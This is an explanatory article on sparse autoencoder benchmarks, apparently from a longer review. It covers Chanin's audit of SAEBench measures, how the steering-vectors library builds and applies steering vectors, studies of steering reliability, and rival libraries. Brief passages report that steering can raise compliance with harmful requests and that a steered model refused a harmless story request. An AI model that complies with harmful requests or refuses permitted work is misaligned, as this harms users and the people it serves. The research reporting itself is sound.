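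Shared weights can also make findings seem more reliable than they are. The Chanin audit cites a study in which only about 30% of features recurred when researchers retrained the same SAE from a different random starting point. Ten groups that load the same Gemma Scope SAE will agree about its latents, but a second training run might not have produced those latents. DeepMind included repeated runs for some of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, so researchers can check whether latents recur without training their own SAEs.

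Mistakes in examples also spread. On its page for the 4B chat model, Google tells users to load an SAE for layer 12 from a folder that should contain only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, according to the list in McDougall and colleagues. Someone probably copied the example from the 270M model's page, since layer 12 is on that model's list and the 4B page mistakenly names the 270M model elsewhere. The example also uses the pre-version 6 form of `from_pretrained`, which still works but produces a warning.

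Even a basic number like L0 can differ between sources. Neuronpedia lists an L0 of 80 for the example SAE, whereas Chanin's audit gives 125 for what appears to be the same one. The two calculations may have used different text or treated the first token of each passage differently. The SAELens guide excludes that token from L0 in one example and includes it in another.

### The audit of SAEBench

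This problem is more serious when a whole field uses the same tests. SAEBench, which Chanin helped write, is the usual way to show that a new SAE design beats an old one. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six of its quality measures.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which, for example, all the doctors are men. It then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a classifier for each of several professions, zeroes the latents that matter most to one of them, and checks whether that classifier loses more accuracy than the others. Both can be run with different numbers of latents.

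Chanin first ran every measure five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, so any change in the score was noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (disentangle score) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
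| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the difference has to be almost as large as the score itself.

For the second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, although training should improve an SAE. SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents.

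Chanin then compared four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE, training each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. With one latent, the original sparse probing test ranked a different version first for each starting point. A researcher who trained each version only once could easily have published the top-ranked version as an improvement.

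For the third test, Chanin used SynthSAEBench to compare 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one built from the benchmark's true features. The perfect SAE scored below 11 of the trained ones on SCR. TPP scores at the standard setting had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the features' directions. Sparse probing scores tracked this recovery fairly well, but nearly every SAE scored above 99% on the easiest version, which left little room to separate good SAEs from excellent ones.

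Chanin concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP, and that sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing, is the most reliable measure. Sae-probes uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the original, and tunes its classifiers more carefully.

But even sae-probes can miss severe damage to an SAE. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent added some other latent's direction, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. sae-probes tests only when latents fire. The shuffled SAE would be useless for steering a model, so a good sae-probes score is little evidence that an SAE will work for steering.

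SCR and TPP fail in several independent ways, so the case against them is strong. The evidence for sae-probes is narrower, because Chanin's comparisons during training used a single language model and the third test depends on SynthSAEBench resembling a language model.

### Doubts about SAEs themselves

A better benchmark would be of little use if SAEs were the wrong tool. The audit cites work in which ordinary classifiers beat SAE-based ones, even with scarce or noisy data, and prompting steered models better than SAEs did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also got negative results in a safety-related test and lowered the priority of basic SAE research in 2025. It still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year, hoping other researchers would find it useful.

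Some of these results are in dispute. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that SAEs with random features match trained ones on several standard tests. But in Chanin's audit, an SAE with random weights scored 0.745 on sae-probes, compared with 0.881 for the trained one, so whether random SAEs match trained ones may depend on which parts are random. A later paper argued that SAEs can outperform simple methods at steering after all. The dispute also inspired a song, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026).

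## How the steering-vectors library finds and applies a direction

A researcher can use the steering-vectors library to steer a model without an SAE or any other second network. The library needs only two short runs of the model for each pair of contrasting prompts.

### From pairs of prompts to a direction

In the sycophancy example from Steering Vectors, the user asks whether the model also believes in healing crystals. Choice A is to agree with the user, and choice B is to reply that there is no evidence for the belief. The two prompts are identical except that the positive one ends with "Answer: A" and the negative one with "Answer: B".

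The library runs the model on both prompts and records the activation at the final token, which here is the answer letter. By then the model has processed the whole question, so the activation can reflect what the letter stands for. The library then subtracts the negative activation from the positive one. By default it does this at every layer, according to Steering Vectors' *train_steering_vector* page, but users can choose particular layers or a different token.

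One pair is rarely enough, because the difference also reflects the letter itself. A direction from the crystal question alone might make the model agree with users, or it might just make the model write "A". The remedy is to use many pairs and put the sycophantic answer under A in half of them and under B in the other half. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the positive and negative prompts, the steering vector at each layer is the average difference:

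v = mean(h⁺ − h⁻)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first tracks sycophancy, and the second is positive for the letter A and negative for B.

- In the first pair, the sycophantic answer is A. The activations are h⁺ = (3, 2) and h⁻ = (1, −2), and the difference is (2, 4).
- In the second pair, the sycophantic answer is B. The activations are h⁺ = (2, −1) and h⁻ = (0, 3), and the difference is (2, −4).

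The average is v = (2, 0). The letter has cancelled out and only sycophancy remains.

While the model generates text, the library adds a multiple m of this vector to its activations:

h′ = h + m·v

If h = (1, 1), a multiplier of 1 gives (3, 1), and a multiplier of 0.5 gives (2, 1), a smaller change. A multiplier of −1 gives (−1, 1), which should make the model less sycophantic than usual.

By default, the library adds a vector to the activations of every token, including those in the user's prompt, at every layer for which it has one. These additions can accumulate because the residual stream carries each one forward to the next layer. If the library added the same vector at all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and the layers did not otherwise change it, the final activation would contain 12 copies. Users can avoid this by training the vector on a single layer. They can also leave the first tokens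 unchanged.

Steering Vectors' *Advanced usage* page describes two alternatives to plain addition. The first removes the part of the activation along v, which turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). The second removes that part and then adds v, giving (2, 1), so every activation ends up with the same amount of sycophancy.

### Principal components and logistic regression

The library can also combine the pairs in two other ways. One is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which a set of points varies most. According to *train with library*, a script from an outside project, the library applies PCA to the differences together with their negatives. In the example, the first number is then always 2 or −2 and the second is always 4 or −4. The second varies more, so PCA picks (0, 1), the direction for the letter, which has nothing to do with sycophancy.

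If the letter had changed the second number by only 1, PCA would have picked (1, 0), the same direction as the mean. But this vector would be half as long as the mean, because the library's PCA vectors always have length 1. So a multiplier that works well with one method may be far too weak or too strong with the other.

Logistic regression trains a classifier to tell positive activations from negative ones and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. If a number in the activations is higher for sycophantic answers on average but varies widely between questions, it counts fully towards the mean but much less towards the classifier's weights. Reducing the influence of noisy numbers helps to detect sycophancy, but the direction that best detects a behaviour may not be the one that best changes it.

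*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation* (2025) compared the three approaches on multiple-choice questions and open-ended writing, and the mean did best on most tasks. The paper also proves that the mean is the best single vector for moving negative examples towards positive ones. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses the mean for its own vectors.

### Hooks instead of wrappers

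Two 2023 papers, *Representation Engineering* and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, inspired the library. The code released with them replaced a model's layers with custom wrappers that contained the original layers and altered their output. The drawbacks, according to Steering Vectors' *About* page, are that someone has to write a new wrapper for every model and every type of layer, and that wrappers change the model's structure, which can surprise users who don't know about it.

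The steering-vectors library uses PyTorch hooks to steer a model. PyTorch, the software that most open language models run on, calls a hook whenever the layer it is attached to produces an output, and continues with whatever the hook returns. The model keeps its original layers and weights. The library normally removes its hooks when a marked block of code ends. Users can also attach hooks by hand, but then the model stays steered until they remove the hooks.

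In a forum comment, chanind compared the library to Baukit, another hook-based tool, and said the goal was for it to work "out-of-the-box on any LLM on huggingface". *implementing activation steering*, a forum tutorial, describes TransformerLens as using hooks internally too. It also lists adding the vector to a layer's bias as a method that needs no hooks.

The steering-vectors library doesn't work with quite every LLM. The instructions on its *Basic usage* page are for PyTorch models of the GPT type, which predict each token from the ones before it. The library finds a model's layers by guessing their names, so if the developers chose unusual names, the user has to supply a pattern such as `transformer.h.{num}`, the pattern for GPT-2. The library also can't attach hooks to a model that a company offers only through an API.

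Speed is a bigger limit for large experiments. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) used custom PyTorch hooks for vLLM, an engine built to run language models quickly. Its experiments took tens of minutes, compared with several hours using tools such as TransformerLens. However, vLLM sometimes recomputes activations it had stored, and the recomputed ones lack the steering.

### The 2024 reliability study

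The library makes steering easy, but Chanin also helped show how often it fails. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (NeurIPS 2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the questions came from a collection that a language model had written to probe traits such as narcissism, religious belief and the desire for power. Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each question separately, whereas earlier work had mostly reported average effects.

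They steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, with mean-difference vectors. They preferred the mean to PCA because its length suits the model's scale, so a multiplier of 1 is roughly comparable across layers. For each question, they measured the gap (the model's score for the target answer minus its score for the other answer) at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of the gap is the question's steerability. If the gap grows from −1 to 2 as the multiplier goes from −1 to 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector pushed the model away from the target answer.

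Steerability varied widely between questions in every set, and in several sets steering backfired on almost half the questions. The researchers searched again for the best layer on the worst sets and found the same layer, so a bad choice of layer doesn't explain these results.

The answer format explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters, as in the crystal example, but vectors still worked better when the target answer had a particular letter, which was A in one set and B in another. Many vectors also worked better when the target answer was "Yes". Balancing removes the letter from the average difference, but the model can still respond differently to the same vector depending on which letter the target answer has. In many sets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

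The researchers also computed vectors with a neutral prompt and tested them with instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Sets that were easy to steer before mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although effects were weaker on average. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour. This tendency was weak, but it is a concern because people want to use steering to produce behaviour a model doesn't normally show.

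The two models largely agreed on which sets were easy to steer, so the problem isn't specific to one model. But choosing between two letters is an artificial task, and the results don't measure how often steering backfires in ordinary conversation.

The study may not have used the steering-vectors library, which the paper doesn't mention. The README of the paper's official codebase describes code that applies vectors with "our steering vectors library", but adds that this simplified code did not produce the published results. The study also steered only the last token, whereas the library steers every token by default. The study's failure rates are therefore evidence about the method, and may differ from those a user would get with the library's default settings.

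*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) later found the same problem and a partial way to predict it. With each of the seven types of training prompt it tested, steering helped on average but moved between 29% and 43% of samples the wrong way. Steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. In the two-number example, each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the mean, because the letter changes the second number by 4. If the letter changed it by 1, the similarity would be 0.89.

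*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) confirmed this and found that steering also works better when the positive and negative activations form clearly separate clusters. Researchers can check both before steering. These checks can show that a vector is likely to be unreliable, but not which inputs it will backfire on.

Steering can also have side effects. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that steering vectors can make models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that removing one component of the vector reduces that risk while preserving most of the intended effect. Several newer benchmarks test for side effects, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that each covers only some of them.

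### Rival libraries

The most similar library is repeng, by Theia Vogel, which appeared in January 2024. It adapts code from *Representation Engineering*, wraps the model and uses PCA by default. Users can export its vectors to llama.cpp, a popular program for running compressed models on ordinary computers. According to PyPI's *repeng* page, repeng can't train vectors for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Its latest version, 0.4.0, dates from December 2024, according to piwheels' *repeng* page.

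The PyPI page also shows what happens when the multiplier is too large. Vogel trained a vector for being high on psychedelic drugs and asked a model to pitch a TV show. With a multiplier of 1, the model proposed a show full of vibrant colours. At 2.2, it began a similar pitch and then repeated the letter "o" over and over.

Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025) introduced *Dialz*, a library that also wraps the model and uses PCA by default. It adds ready-made sets of prompt pairs, scores for how strongly a text matches a vector, and coloured displays of the match at each token. Siddique et al. presented these as features that repeng and steering-vectors lack.

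They tested Dialz on 150 prompts designed to draw stereotypes from Mistral 7B. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (least stereotypical) to 10:

| Topic | No intervention | Added instruction to be fair | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Gender | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Religion | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Steering did much better than the instruction on race and religion, and about as well on gender. But in the example that Siddique and colleagues print, the steered model refuses to write a story. A refusal contains few stereotypes, so the ratings may partly measure unhelpfulness.

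Other toolkits are broader or faster. *EasyEdit2* (2025) comes with trained vectors and tools for evaluating them. *AI Steerability 360*, by Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, combines activation steering with changes to prompts, weights and decoding. *EasySteer* (2025) and *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) steer models inside vLLM, and EasySteer can also fetch SAE directions from Neuronpedia.

### Authorship, upkeep and use

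Siddique and colleagues credit the steering-vectors library to the researchers behind the 2024 study. This fits the phrase "our steering vectors library" in the study's README and Chanin's comment that "we built" it. These sources don't show how much of it each person wrote.

The latest known release of steering-vectors is 0.12.2. Kent Overstreet, the developer of the Linux file system bcachefs, had it installed in April 2026 (Overstreet, *Commit graph*, 2026). The package was therefore still usable then, though this doesn't show that anyone was still developing it. It may not need much development, since it does one small job and the installable file for version 0.10.1 is only 14 kilobytes.

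The steering-vectors library has few documented uses. Tan and colleagues use it in their simplified code, and Overstreet uses it to find directions for concepts. There is far less evidence of use than for SAELens, and too little to call the library standard infrastructure. One likely reason is that the basic calculation is short enough for researchers to write themselves. Overstreet had done so before trying the library, and *Fluid Representations* used its own hooks.
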